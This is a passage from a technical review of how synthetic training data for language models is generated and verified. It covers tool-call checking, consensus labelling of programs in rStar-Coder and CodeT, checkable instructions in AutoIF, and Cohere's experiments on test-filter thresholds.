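A script then checks that every function in each conversation exists, that each required parameter appears exactly once, and that values have the right type and fall within any stated range. It also compares the assistant's statements with the simulated results to catch errors such as a reported temperature that the function never returned. GPT-4o then judges whether the calls do what the user asked and gives a confidence score, and the pipeline accepts a conversation only if the score is above 0.75.

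People reviewed the roughly 5% of conversations that failed the rules or got a low score, and corrected them where necessary. This took about 15 hours, or around four minutes per conversation. Dropping all of these conversations would have lost some that needed only a small correction.

In the team's own analysis, fewer than 5% of the conversations still had errors after the two automatic checks. More than 80% of those errors were in extracting parameter values from the conversation. Few involved the wrong function or a misunderstood intention.

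The error rate is close to the 4.7% in APIGen's data, which was filtered with real calls. Running the calls may still have helped, because Gemini 2.5 Pro is a much stronger teacher than the 2024 models and would probably have made fewer mistakes before any filtering. The kind of error is more informative than the rate. The APIGen inspectors also found inaccurate parameter values, which a live service is worst at detecting. A weather service will accept any real city, and a hotel search will accept any future date, even if the user asked for a different one.

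The team trained the small model Qwen3-8B on the finished data. Its score on the main part of BFCL rose from 88.60% to 93.31%, but the functions in its training data came from that benchmark. On two benchmarks with other functions, its scores rose from 55.56% to 64.79% and from 70.79% to 78.64%, respectively. The checks helped, since models trained on the unchecked conversations did worse.

Invented results can hide differences between a function's description and the real service. If the service returns temperatures in kelvin or needs a numeric code for each city, and the description omits this, neither the rules nor the judge can detect it. The student then learns to make calls that fit the description but not the real service.

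### Simulated tools

Recent projects therefore try to keep the safety of a simulation while avoiding such invented behaviour. They differ mainly in what they use in place of the real tool.

| What answers the call | What a successful call establishes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The live service | The service accepted it at that moment | Outages, changing results, real side effects |
| A language model | The model found the call plausible | A reply that the real service would not give |
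| Code with a small database | The call works on this copy | The copy follows different rules from the original |
| Recorded replies from the real service | The reply is based on real behaviour | No recorded call is similar enough |

The second approach needs no programming for each tool and has become cheap. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) simulates all of the tools with an 8-billion-parameter model that anyone can download. The weakness of this approach is that a model can lose track of earlier changes. It might confirm that it has cancelled an order and, two turns later, list the order as active.

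*State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) addresses contradictory replies by storing a record of the simulated world that every reply must agree with. If the record lists an order as cancelled, a later reply cannot show it as active. The team scored its own data 9.66 out of 10 on a measure of hallucination in tool calls, over more than 49,000 samples. But replies can be consistent with each other and still differ from what the real service would return.

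*Firefly* (2026) argues that invented replies often do differ in this way. In its method, a model explores nearly a thousand real tools on hundreds of servers, guided towards combinations that make sense together, and the final task is decided only after the exploration has produced something. If a model writes the task first, the tools may be unable to do it, and there is no observed result to establish the correct answer. Because live services change over time, *Firefly* also uses a simulator that answers later calls by looking up similar ones in the recorded results, so training can continue when the original service is down.

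Not every builder can create such an environment. IBM researchers note in *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (2026) that companies may not allow it for data security reasons, and that tools collected from several sources may not share any data. Their method generates conversations that look as if they came from a working environment, partly by letting the user's request imply some of the earlier calls. Models trained on this data improved even on benchmarks that have a working environment.

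### Checking the final state

With code and a database, a builder can check what the calls did as well as whether they succeeded. Suppose Ana, the customer from the shop database, has ordered a lamp and a chair and writes, "Please cancel the lamp." A call that cancels the chair runs without error, so it would pass APIGen's execution check. Comparing the final state with the correct one, in which only the lamp order is cancelled, catches the mistake. This comparison also accepts different routes to the right result. A model could search for the lamp by name or list all of Ana's orders first, and pass either way.

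This matters more as conversations get longer, because there are more correct routes and more chances for an early mistake to affect later calls. APIGen produced only single exchanges. Salesforce's 2025 successor, APIGen-MT, first writes a blueprint of each task that includes the correct actions, and several models review it. Simulated users and assistants then act out the conversation. TOUCAN collected 1.5 million records of tool use from nearly 500 real servers. *Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes both for still yielding fixed records. Such records suit fine-tuning, but reinforcement learning needs an environment that can respond to a model's new attempts and a check that can score them.

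The final state is a reference result, which APIGen did not have. If a builder gets it by running the teacher's own calls, those calls may not match the request, as with synthetic SQL queries. The teacher might write "Please cancel the lamp" beside calls that cancel both orders, and every correct attempt would then fail. *StateForge* (2026) works out which changes are possible in the environment, bases its tasks on those changes and separately checks whether each task matches its target. It also varies the conditions while keeping the goal the same, for instance by having the user reveal the goal gradually.

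As with SQL queries, a model can reach the right result by luck. If Ana had only one order, a model that always cancels the first order it finds would pass.

Many requests change nothing, so comparing final states can miss a wrong call. If a user asks about the weather in Palo Alto and the model looks up the weather in Paris, the state stays the same, as it would after the correct call. For these requests, the builder has to check the answer the user receives. A simulated environment makes this possible because the builder can keep the weather in Palo Alto fixed.

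## rStar-Coder: agreement between programs when no answer is known

When a language model invents a programming problem, there is no answer key or live service to check solutions against. The model could also write the expected outputs, as in the Llama 3 pipeline. In consensus labelling, the builder instead collects many independently written programs, runs them on the same inputs, and treats the output that most of them produce as correct.

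*rStar-Coder* (2025) describes how a team at Microsoft Research Asia used this method to build 380,560 competitive programming problems. Contestants in competitive programming write programs that must give the right output on hidden, often very large inputs within a time limit.

### Inventing the problems and their inputs

rStar-Coder collected 57,215 problems from contest websites and olympiads, then removed duplicates and those without a reference solution, leaving 37,754 seed problems. It gave OpenAI's GPT-4o each seed with its solution and asked the model to identify the skills the problem tested, then write new problems that tested similar ones. Without the solution, GPT-4o often wrote problems that made no sense or had no answer, because it could not solve many of the seeds itself. With the solutions, it produced 1,565,632 new problems. Some changed only the story, while others changed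 the constraints, so the seed's solution could not serve as the answer.

GPT-4o also wrote two functions for each problem, a generator and a validator. The generator returns a random input of a given size, and the validator checks whether an input obeys the problem's constraints. For a problem about a list of up to 100,000 numbers, the generator might receive the size 5 and return a list of five numbers. The pipeline called each generator with sizes from 1 to 9 and then with powers of ten up to 100,000, and discarded any input that the validator rejected.

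When the team asked GPT-4o to write inputs directly, most were small and none was larger than about 1,000. The team built two training sets from the same 150,000 problems, one with these inputs and one with the generated inputs. The model trained on the set with generated inputs scored 44.6% on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems, and the other scored 42.9%. The gain is small and comes from a single pair of training runs.

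The validator gives limited protection because GPT-4o wrote both it and the generator. If both functions contain the same mistake about a constraint, the generator could produce invalid inputs and the validator could approve them. Correct programs may handle an invalid input differently, and the pipeline would then drop a good problem because their outputs disagree.

### Sixteen programs and at least fifty inputs

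QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, wrote 16 solutions to each new problem, and the pipeline ran them all on the same set of at least 50 inputs. If at least 60% of the solutions (10 of the 16) gave identical outputs on every input, the pipeline accepted those outputs as the expected results and those solutions as correct. Otherwise it dropped the problem.

Requiring programs to agree on every input is much stricter than taking a separate vote on each input. Two wrong programs can easily print the same number for one input, but they are unlikely to match on 50 inputs unless they share a mistake. The rule also rejects problems that allow several right answers, such as "print any shortest route", because correct programs may print different ones.

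From each accepted problem, the team kept only the solution that ran fastest. (They report 2.25 million solutions before this step, or about six per problem. The 60% rule implies at least ten, so the pipeline must have dropped some solutions at another stage or drawn fewer for some problems.)

rStar-Coder tested the labels by comparing the majority output with the reference solution's output on 3,150 inputs for 64 seed problems. The majority was right on 96.8% of them. When GPT-4o wrote inputs and outputs directly, only 12.7% of the outputs were right.

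People wrote the 64 test problems, but the method is meant for synthetic ones. Contest problems written by experts usually have clear wording and a definite answer, and QwQ may have seen some of them in training. Both would make agreement on the right output more likely. On the other hand, rStar-Coder describes a simple majority vote for this test and doesn't mention the 60% rule, which might have removed some of the wrong labels.

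The 96.8% is also a rate per input, while a builder needs to know how many problems have a fully correct set of tests. About 100 labels were wrong, and each problem had about 49 inputs, so the errors could all come from two or three problems. If they were spread at random, only about 20% of the problems would have no wrong label (0.968⁴⁹ ≈ 0.20). The errors are probably concentrated, because a program that misunderstands a problem tends to fail on many inputs, but the paper doesn't give the breakdown.

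### When one model writes the solution and the outputs

The 12.7% figure describes outputs before any filtering, so it doesn't show how reliable a pipeline is when a model writes its own expected outputs and the results are then filtered. In *KodCode*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write a solution and a set of tests for each question, and kept them only if the solution passed every test and the tests exercised every branch of the code. On 381 LiveCodeBench questions that already had reliable tests, only 190 solutions passed the tests GPT-4o had written, but 189 of those were right. On 90 simpler questions from another benchmark, MBPP, 80 solutions passed, and 78 of those were judged right after a manual review of unclear cases.

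So wrongly predicted outputs mostly cost the pipeline good questions, which makes precision high and yield low, at least on questions written by people.

Xu and colleagues gave each question up to ten attempts to avoid losing too many hard ones. Each new attempt replaced both the solution and the tests, because a single wrong test would reject every correct solution. The new tests had to cover at least as many branches as the old ones, so GPT-4o couldn't pass just by writing tests that covered less. Raising the limit from one attempt to five increased the share of questions with a passing solution by more than 20 percentage points, and raising it from five to ten added about 4 more.

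The losses were still uneven. GPT-4o failed all ten attempts on 4% of the simplest questions, but on 51% of those modelled on problems from the contest website Codeforces and 57% of those modelled on the CodeContests collection. The paper suggests that questions with no passing attempt are probably flawed. Many may be, but the failure rate rises so sharply with difficulty that GPT-4o probably also failed to solve many sound questions.

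Wrong expected outputs in tests do less harm when a builder only needs to rank solutions. In *Scoring Verifiers*, Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) had models write ten tests for each problem, then ranked five solutions of varying quality by how many tests they passed. On problems from HumanEval+, the best solution ranked first 76.8% of the time with GPT-4o's tests and 88.2% with those from OpenAI's o3-mini. With more tests, DeepSeek-R1 reached 91.6%. All five solutions usually fail a test with a wrong expected output, so their order doesn't change. But if a filter requires solutions to pass every test, one wrong expected output is enough to reject a correct solution.

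### The price of a threshold

The 60% rule needs no expected outputs from a model, but it is hard on difficult problems. Suppose each solution is right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least k of 16 are right is

P(at least k right) = Σ C(16, j) pʲ (1 − p)¹⁶⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to 16

where C(16, j) is the number of ways to choose j solutions from 16. The table gives the result for the 60% rule and for a looser 40% rule. The last column shows the chance of keeping at least one right solution if the builder already knew the answers.

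| Chance that each solution is right | At least 10 of 16 right (60% rule) | At least 7 of 16 right (40% rule) | At least 1 of 16 right (answers known) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 97% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 77% | almost 100% |
| 0.3 | 0.7% | 17.5% | 99.7% |

With ordinary rejection sampling, a problem with p = 0.8 yields 2.7 times as many correct solutions as one with p = 0.3. Under the 60% rule, the problem with p = 0.8 is about 140 times as likely to be accepted. DART-Math made extra attempts at hard problems, but that does not help here. Drawing 160 solutions instead of 16 would make a problem with p = 0.3 even less likely to pass, because the share of correct solutions would tend to be closer to 30%.

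The Microsoft team therefore lowered the threshold to 40% for new problems whose Codeforces seed had a difficulty rating above 1600. This raises the chance of keeping a problem with p = 0.3 from 0.7% to 17.5%. But if 30% of the solutions share one mistake, the chance that enough of them agree on the wrong output rises by the same amount. The lower threshold requires only seven of 16 solutions to agree, so two groups with different outputs could both qualify, and the paper doesn't cover this case.

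### Which problems survived

Overall, the filter kept 380,560 of the 1,565,632 invented problems, or 24%. The yield depended strongly on where the seed problems came from.

| Source of the seed problem | Invented | Kept | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| USA Computing Olympiad (USACO) | 20,610 | 7,095 | 34% |
| AtCoder | 88,103 | 29,096 | 33% |
| HackerRank | 35,959 | 11,707 | 33% |
| GeeksForGeeks | 116,809 | 37,060 | 32% |
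| HackerEarth | 166,385 | 48,185 | 29% |
| CodeChef | 164,646 | 46,749 | 28% |
| Codeforces | 706,289 | 170,713 | 24% |
| AIZU | 100,712 | 17,386 | 17% |
| CodeWars | 108,565 | 8,520 | 8% |
| International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) | 24,760 | 1,767 | 7% |
| LeetCode | 32,794 | 2,282 | 7% |

Difficulty alone does not explain this pattern. LeetCode is known for job-interview questions and the IOI for some of the world's hardest contest problems, yet both had a 7% yield. USACO, also an olympiad, had the highest yield.

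Input format may be part of the reason. Problems on LeetCode and CodeWars usually ask for a function, as do many recent IOI problems, but this pipeline feeds each program its input as lines of text. Programs that expect different layouts for that text would crash or disagree even if their logic was right. This is only a guess, since the paper doesn't discuss the differences, but if it is right, many of the rejected problems were good.

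The seed problems had reference solutions, so the team treated them differently. They ran the reference solutions on the new inputs to get the expected outputs, had QwQ write 16 solutions with detailed reasoning, and kept the ones that passed every test. If none of the 16 passed, they kept all of them, reasoning that some intermediate steps might be correct and useful. As a result, the tests filter out nothing on the problems that QwQ could not solve.

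The paper doesn't report how many seed problems this affected. The dataset has about 580,000 examples, about 200,000 of them from seed problems. If QwQ had failed on a tenth of the seed problems, its failed solutions to them would make up about 60,000 examples, or 10% of the dataset.

### When programs share a mistake

The threshold calculation assumes that the solutions are independent, and trusting a consensus also assumes that wrong programs fail in different ways. If each solution had a 50% chance of being wrong, and wrong solutions were spread evenly among ten mistakes, the chance that at least ten of the 16 would share the same mistake would be less than one in 100 million.

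But one model wrote all 16 solutions from the same text. If the model misreads that text in the same way in 70% of its attempts, the chance that at least 10 of the 16 solutions agree on the wrong outputs is 82%. Testing more inputs wouldn't help, because programs based on the same misreading agree on every input. Similarly, the two wrong queries in the shop database outvoted the right one.

An earlier method that relies on agreement shows how this happens. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, wanted to pick the best of many solutions to a problem. The model wrote both the solutions and the tests, including expected outputs. The researchers ran every solution on every test and grouped the solutions that passed exactly the same tests. The score of a group is

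score = number of solutions in the group × number of tests they pass

In their example, the task is to return the square of a number. Two solutions pass the same three tests, so their group scores 2 × 3 = 6. Another solution passes four tests, but no other solution passes the same four, so it scores 1 × 4 = 4. The method picks a solution from the first group. On HumanEval, this raised the share of problems that OpenAI's strongest Codex model solved from 47.0% to 65.8%. On the hardest contest problems, it made little difference.

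Chen and colleagues also looked at the failures of a weaker Codex model. For 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems, the model had written at least one correct solution, but the top group was wrong. They attributed about 20% of these cases to causes such as ambiguous wording and missing corner cases, and the rest to the model's failure to understand the problem.

One task was to sort a list in ascending or descending order, depending on whether "sum( first index value, last index value)" was odd or even. Four solutions mistakenly added up the whole list instead of only the first and last values. They passed 138 tests, for a score of 552. Three correct solutions passed 158 tests, for a score of 474. The incorrect solutions scored higher because the same misreading appeared in the tests.

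The 60% rule would have rejected both groups, since neither contained more than a few of the 100 solutions. Requiring a large share to agree thus protects against a misreading found in a minority of solutions, but not against one that most of them share. An invented problem can also lack a clearly wrong reading, because no author intended a particular one. The most common reading may be the best available guide to what the text means, but a student model trained on it will also learn its teacher's consistent mistakes.

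IBM researchers turned the CodeT score into a filter for training data, which they call Dual Agreement. Thakur, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Think Like You Execute*, used 5 solutions and 25 tests for each problem and kept the highest-scoring group. They checked the method on 500 problems with known solutions:

| Score of the top group | Problems | Share with a correct solution |
|---|---|---|
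| Below 15 | 99 | 6.1% |
| 15 to 30 | 63 | 74.6% |
| 30 to 60 | 179 | 96.6% |
| Above 60 | 159 | 96.9% |

Accepting only scores above 30 would keep solutions to 338 problems, about 97% of them correct, and discard 53 of the 380 correct solutions. With 25 tests, a single solution can score at most 25, so this threshold also requires at least two solutions to agree.

Precision barely changes between the last two rows. Errors from chance agreement should become rarer as the score rises, so the remaining errors are more likely to come from mistakes the programs share. However, each row contains only five or six errors. Thakur and colleagues warn that solutions with a strong consensus "could all be wrong in the same way".

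The selection still appears to help. rStar-Coder used the chosen programs to write step-by-step explanations of how code runs, then trained a small Qwen model on them. The model scored 68.2% on a test of predicting what programs do, compared with 62.1% when the pipeline wrote only one solution and one test for each problem.

Other projects try to make the votes more varied. *DuET* (2026) predicts a test's output both by running generated code and by having a language model work through pseudocode, an informal outline of a program, and combines the results in a weighted vote. This can help when the plan is right but the code has a bug, though misreading the problem could still produce the same wrong output both ways. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) applies the CodeT idea to the tests themselves, discarding those the agreement check marks as invalid. Drawing solutions from several unrelated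 models is another way to reduce shared mistakes, but Microsoft's 16 solutions all came from QwQ.

### Tests that are too easy

Tests built from agreed answers can also be weak even when every answer is correct. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *CodeScaler* that challenging tests tend to fail the agreement check, so the pipeline discards them. Their example is an invented problem from the rStar-Coder data, in which a council plants four types of flower in a row of 2n − 2 spaces. The task is to count the arrangements that contain exactly n successive flowers of the same type, for n from 3 to 30.

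The dataset's tests cover only n = 3 to 9. The researchers wrote a program that tries every arrangement by either repeating the last flower type or changing it at each space. This takes about 2²ⁿ⁻³ steps. For n = 9, that is about 33,000 steps and runs almost instantly, but for n = 30 it is more than 10¹⁷ and would never finish in a contest. The program passes all seven tests, so a filter or training reward based on those tests would accept it.

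This is a real gap, but failed agreement may not be its main cause. Zhu and colleagues call failed agreement only the likely explanation. As described in *rStar-Coder*, the pipeline drops the whole problem when too few programs agree on every input, and doesn't remove individual tests. A simpler explanation is the list of input sizes, which runs from 1 to 9 and then jumps to 10 and 100, so for a range of 3 to 30 it contains nothing above 10. Only the missing test for n = 10 needs another explanation, and the slow program would have passed that test too. Adding a few sizes near each problem's upper limit would probably catch many programs like this one.

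On a very large input, slow but correct solutions can time out while fast ones finish, which breaks the agreement. A problem whose hardest inputs separate good solutions from bad ones is therefore less likely to reach 60% agreement than one where any reasonable program works.

Zhu's team also tested whether these weaknesses matter in reinforcement learning, where a model is rewarded for passing all the tests. They compared KodCode and rStar-Coder with DeepCoder, a set of about 24,000 existing problems whose official solutions pass all of their tests. The table gives average scores on four coding benchmarks.

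| Problems used for training | 8-billion-parameter model | 14-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 31.8% |
| KodCode | 33.5% | 37.7% |
| *rStar-Coder* | 35.4% | 38.4% |
| DeepCoder | 37.0% | 39.1% |

The smallest dataset did best. Each run used at most 32,000 problems (250 steps of 128), so the larger datasets had little chance to benefit from their size. The comparison mostly reflects the quality of the problems and tests, and how well they match the benchmarks. The gap between rStar-Coder and DeepCoder is small enough that chance may explain some of it. The researchers also had a reason to look for faults in tests, because they were proposing a model that scores code without running it. Training on the same rStar-Coder problems worked slightly better with that model's scores as the reward than with the tests.

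Microsoft also got better results from problems with a known answer. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only on the seed problems scored 49.7% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 46.8% for one trained only on the invented problems, even though the seed problems supplied about half as many examples. Training on both gave 57.3%, so the invented problems are a valuable addition, although their labels are less certain.

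### Instructions that code can check

The same idea can extend beyond programming to requests such as "Keep your response under 20 characters in length". The response is ordinary text, but a short program can count its characters. Dong, Lu and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team used this in AutoIF, a pipeline that creates training data for following instructions (*Self-Play with Execution Feedback*, 2025).

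The team wrote a few seed instructions by hand, each with a single constraint, and had a model write variations. The model then wrote several checking functions for each instruction, along with test cases that each pair a sample response with the verdict a checker should give. For the length limit, "Yes." should pass and "Yes, I'm familiar with OET." should fail.

Since the correct functions and test cases aren't known in advance, the pipeline checks them against each other. It keeps a function only if it gives the expected verdict on more than half of the test cases, and a test case only if more than half of the functions give its expected verdict. This threshold is looser than rStar-Coder's, so a shared misreading of the instruction could easily pass. The pipeline therefore also has the model describe each function in words, and drops the instruction if a second model finds that the description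 contradicts the instruction.

The pipeline then attaches the surviving instructions to questions that people have asked chatbots, has a model write several answers to each, and keeps the answers that satisfy more than half of the checking functions. Finally, a model scores how well the instruction fits the question, because some combinations make no sense, such as a news article of at most two words. Between 26% and 34% of the samples passed this last check, depending on the model that ran the pipeline.

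Most of the gain from training came from the quality checks. A small Qwen model followed 53.4% of the instructions in the IFEval benchmark before training and 57.9% afterwards. When the training data went through none of these checks, the model reached only 54.1%. Removing the cross-check between functions and test cases lowered the score by 3.0 points, more than removing any other single check.

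Dong and colleagues varied the share of checking functions that an answer had to satisfy, and the trained model did best at 80%. Requiring all of them left less data and lowered the score. Some of the functions were probably wrong, so this would also reject good answers. Raising the pass rate that the functions themselves needed on the test cases improved the results throughout the range they tried.

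Training on these instructions also helped the same small model follow instructions that code can't check. Its score on FollowBench, where GPT-4 grades responses to more open-ended requests, rose from 52.3% to 56.6%. But the checks cover only part of what people ask for. The answer "Yes." satisfies the length limit whether or not it is true. One of the paper's examples asks for text in Shakespearean style of no more than 50 tokens, and a function can count the tokens but can't judge the style. The pipeline discards any instruction without a working checker, so its data can teach a model to respect word limits but contains no examples of writing like Shakespeare on request.

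## Cohere's experiments on how strict the tests should be

When Dong and colleagues built data from instructions that code can check, they got the best results by requiring answers to satisfy 80% of the checking functions instead of all of them. At Cohere, which develops language models, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues studied the same choice for programs in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025). They trained the same small model on data filtered in different ways and compared the results.

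Gureja and colleagues keep a solution only if it passes at least a fraction τ of its tests. Most pipelines use τ = 1, so a solution must pass every test. The team was worried about pipelines in which a model writes both the solutions and the tests. Only solutions that pass enough of these tests reach the training data, so faulty or incomplete tests limit the data's quality and variety, however many solutions the teacher produces. The team calls this limit the verification ceiling. The OpenThoughts project had found no benefit from filtering with model-written tests, which was one motive for the study.

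### The setup

Every run started from the 7-billion-parameter base version of Cohere's Command model. The training data contained 70,000 synthetic examples chosen by the filter under study and 70,000 existing competitive programming examples that were the same in every run. Another 5% of the mixture was unrelated to code. Unless stated otherwise, DeepSeek-V3 wrote the synthetic problems, solutions and tests. The team trained each model three times with different random seeds and averaged the scores.

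The main score is pass@1 on six benchmarks in Python, C++, Java and JavaScript, weighted by size. The benchmarks contain 3,883 problems, so one percentage point is about 39 problems. About 70% of the problems are in Python.

The number of synthetic examples is fixed at 70,000, so with a stricter filter the team draws them from a smaller pool with a different mix of problems. Most of the experiments therefore change both the share of wrong solutions and the selection of problems.

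### Better tests and more tests

The team first varied how DeepSeek-V3 wrote the tests and kept only solutions that passed all of them. The table shows how much each trained model improved over the base model.

| Tests | What the test writer sees | What the prompt asks for | Gain in pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | The problem | At least three tests, two of them with non-trivial inputs | About 3 points |
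| Structured | The problem, one solution and the minimal tests | About eight tests, with more edge cases and error handling | About 6 points |
| Contrastive | The problem and several solutions | Five to eight tests that expose faults in those solutions | About 7 points |

Structured tests thus added 3 points over minimal ones, and contrastive tests added 1 more. To check that the tests had become harder, the team had another Cohere model compare sets of tests for 100 problems. It judged the structured set harder than the minimal one in 92 cases, and the contrastive set harder than the structured one in 64.

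Harder tests can be wrong. The structured and contrastive prompts both call for tests of error handling or invalid inputs, which the problem may never mention. The contrastive prompt also calls for inputs that would defeat "a correct but un-optimized code solution". Read literally, it requires every solution shown to fail at least one test, which is impossible with correct tests if one of the solutions is right. The team did not measure how often these richer tests rejected correct programs. The higher scores suggest that the extra checking helped more than any such rejections hurt.

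The second experiment kept the prompt the same and varied the number of tests from one to four. The average score rose by 3 points from one test to two, then fell with three or four.

To see what the extra tests had removed, the team had Command A, a larger Cohere model, rate each problem's difficulty from 1 to 5. The share of hard problems shrank as the number of tests grew. Wrong expected outputs could cause this decline. If a model predicts the wrong output in 5% of tests for easy problems and 30% for hard ones, a correct solution to an easy problem passes one test 95% of the time and all four tests 81% of the time. For a hard problem, the figures are 70% and 24%. The filter would therefore keep correct solutions to hard problems about three quarters as often as correct solutions to easy ones with one test, but less than a third as often with four.

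The score went up with the structured sets, which contained about eight tests. Gureja and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the tests. Another possible reason is that the structured prompt includes a solution, so the model can base the expected outputs on what the code appears to do. That would reduce false rejects but also let some of the solution's mistakes into the tests.

The team then tested the effect of difficulty directly with two training sets. One had 40% hard, 40% medium and 20% easy problems, and the other had 20% hard, 40% medium and 40% easy. Training on the harder mix gave scores 6 points higher on average. This was the largest difference in the study and twice the gain from structured tests. The team got this result with a loose threshold of τ = 0.6, which they needed to have enough hard examples.

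DART-Math's small general models gained a similar amount on MATH from a harder mix, while the models that were already strong at mathematics gained little. Cohere's experiments used a single small model, so a stronger student might also gain less. Command A's ratings are another weak point, because it judged difficulty from the text of the problem and a solution and may have rated long or detailed problems as hard. Those problems could be better training examples for reasons other than difficulty.

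### Relaxing the threshold

Gureja and colleagues next tried thresholds of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, with the same number of training examples each time. In most languages, thresholds between 0.6 and 0.8 gave the best results. The researchers reported gains of 2 to 4 points from relaxing the threshold or replacing the tests with a language model judge.

But the benefit depended on the type of test. On LBPP, a benchmark written to be harder than similar ones, lowering τ from 1 to 0.7 raised the score by 1 point with structured tests and by less with contrastive ones. With minimal tests, it lowered the score by 0.5 points.

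A simple calculation shows why more tests leave room for a looser rule. Suppose a correct solution fails 10% of the tests because their expected outputs are wrong, and a wrong solution passes half of the tests by luck. If the tests are independent, the filter keeps the following shares:

| Number of tests | Passes required | Correct solutions kept | Wrong solutions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 73% | 12.5% |
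| 3 | 2 | 97% | 50% |
| 8 | 8 | 43% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 6 | 96% | 14% |

With three tests, allowing one failure accepts half of the wrong solutions. With eight tests, allowing two failures accepts about as many wrong solutions as a strict three-test filter does, and it keeps nearly all the correct ones. In practice, errors in the tests are rarely independent. A test writer who misreads the problem may get most of the expected outputs wrong, and then no reasonable threshold will keep a correct solution.

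The measured differences are small. LBPP has 633 problems, so a gain of 1 point is about six more problems solved and a loss of 0.5 points is about three fewer. The minimal prompt asks for at least three tests. For problems with exactly three, lowering the threshold to 0.7 changed nothing, because a solution that passes two scores only 0.67.

The gain from relaxing τ may also come mostly from the problems it brings back. A lower threshold readmits problems whose tests are partly wrong, and many of those are hard. In the difficulty experiment, having more hard problems helped a great deal. Because the mix of problems changed along with the threshold, the threshold experiments cannot show whether partly failing solutions are useful in themselves.

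The results with judges raise the same doubt. The team had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the attempts at each problem and pick one that looked correct, without running any code. Models trained on either judge's choices did about as well as the model trained with structured tests, and better than the one trained with minimal tests. Yet each judge's selection overlapped with the structured selection by only about 33%, and the judges' selections overlapped with each other by 49%.

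Using three models instead of one to write the tests raised scores by 3 points in C++ and 1 point in Java, but lowered them by 1 point in Python and 0.1 in JavaScript.

### What the experts found

To find out how good the synthetic tests were, the team took 300 Python examples from its pipeline, 200 with solutions that had passed minimal tests and 100 with solutions that had failed them. Junior programming experts judged whether each set of tests was correct and complete, then wrote more tests, especially for edge cases and error handling. Two senior experts reviewed the new tests and fixed or extended them.

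Only 21% of the synthetic test sets were correct and complete. Another 53.6% were correct but incomplete, so a wrong solution could pass them, and about a quarter had errors. The paper gives the total share of correct sets as 76.3%, although 21% and 53.6% add up to 74.6%. These percentages exclude 27 examples that the experts marked as "unsure".

The team then ran each solution on the experts' tests and compared the verdicts using Cohen's kappa, written κ. Two filters that each accept most solutions will often agree by chance, and κ corrects for this:

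κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is how often the two verdicts agree, and pₑ is how often they would agree if they were unrelated. Perfect agreement gives κ = 1, and chance agreement gives 0. The synthetic and expert tests had a κ of 0.07. The junior and senior experts' tests had a κ of 0.77, so the experts largely agreed.

The junior experts' tests passed 49% of the solutions that the synthetic tests rejected. The table shows a split of the 300 solutions that fits both this figure and the κ of 0.07, if we treat the junior and senior experts' tests as the same.

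| | Pass the experts' tests | Fail the experts' tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the synthetic tests | 113 | 87 | 200 |
| Rejected by the synthetic tests | 49 | 51 | 100 |
| Total | 162 | 138 | 300 |

The verdicts agree on 164 solutions, or 54.7%. Unrelated verdicts with the same totals would agree on 51.3%, which gives κ = 0.07. The filter barely separates good solutions from bad ones on this split, where 57% of the accepted solutions pass the experts' tests, compared with 49% of the rejected ones.

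The problem is probably not quite that bad. Since the experts targeted edge cases and error handling, some solutions may have failed only on inputs that the request never mentioned. The audit also covered only the minimal tests, which were the weakest of the three kinds, and not the structured or contrastive ones.

Errors in the tests don't fully explain the disagreement, because κ was still only 0.09 on the examples whose synthetic tests the experts had verified as correct. The experts found more incomplete test sets than faulty ones, and an incomplete set can accept wrong solutions, so false accepts are probably the more common problem among these examples. The faulty sets would matter most among the rejected solutions.

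*X-Coder* reports a better audit result for tests whose expected outputs come from a vote. A manual check of 150 of its synthetic tasks found that 90% were well defined, and that the chosen solution and the voted outputs were each correct in 87.3% of tasks. Of the incorrect outputs, 94% came from tasks that asked for a function without specifying how the program should read input and print results. A program that only defines a function prints nothing, so the programs written for such a task can all agree on an empty expected output. A simple rule now removes these tasks.

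In the *X-Coder* audit, reviewers checked only whether the expected outputs were right. Cohere's experts also checked whether the tests missed important cases, and most of the test sets they faulted had correct outputs but were incomplete.

### Passing and failing solutions to the same problems

The filter agrees poorly with experts, so the team tested whether it was still worth using. For each of 41,000 problems, they collected one solution that counted as passing and one that counted as failing, then trained one model on the passing solutions and another on the failing ones. The model trained on passing solutions scored 3 points higher.

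This is the study's best evidence that filtering matters, because the choice of problems cannot explain the difference. But the passing solutions passed 85% of their tests on average and the failing ones passed 5%, so the experiment doesn't show whether τ = 0.7 or τ = 1 is better. It could also only use problems for which the teacher produced both kinds of solution, and the team notes that such pairs are harder to get for difficult problems.

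A gap of 3 points is modest for such a large difference in quality. SelfCodeAlign found a gap of 7.3 points between passing and failing responses on a single benchmark, though that experiment did not hold the problems fixed. In Cohere's runs, the 70,000 existing examples may have hidden part of the damage. Some of the failing programs may also have been correct. For example, a program will fail every test if its function has a different name from the one the tests call.

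The team also compared training on solutions written by people with training on model-written solutions to the same problems. The model trained on model-written solutions came within 1 point of the one trained on human solutions. Training on two or five solutions per problem gave a higher average score than training on one. The paper's abstract describes these as diverse correct solutions, but on average they passed only about half of their tests. Either many partly wrong solutions are still useful for training or the tests were often wrong, and the audit makes the second explanation plausible.

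### Tests that reject correct programs

Cohere's pipeline had no solutions already known to be right, so the team had to hire experts to find false rejects. Two projects from 2026 could measure them on a larger scale. Both report "false positives", but with opposite meanings:

| Source | What "false positive" refers to | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Gureja and colleagues | A wrong solution that passes the tests | False accept |
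| *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* | A wrong solution that passes the tests | False accept |
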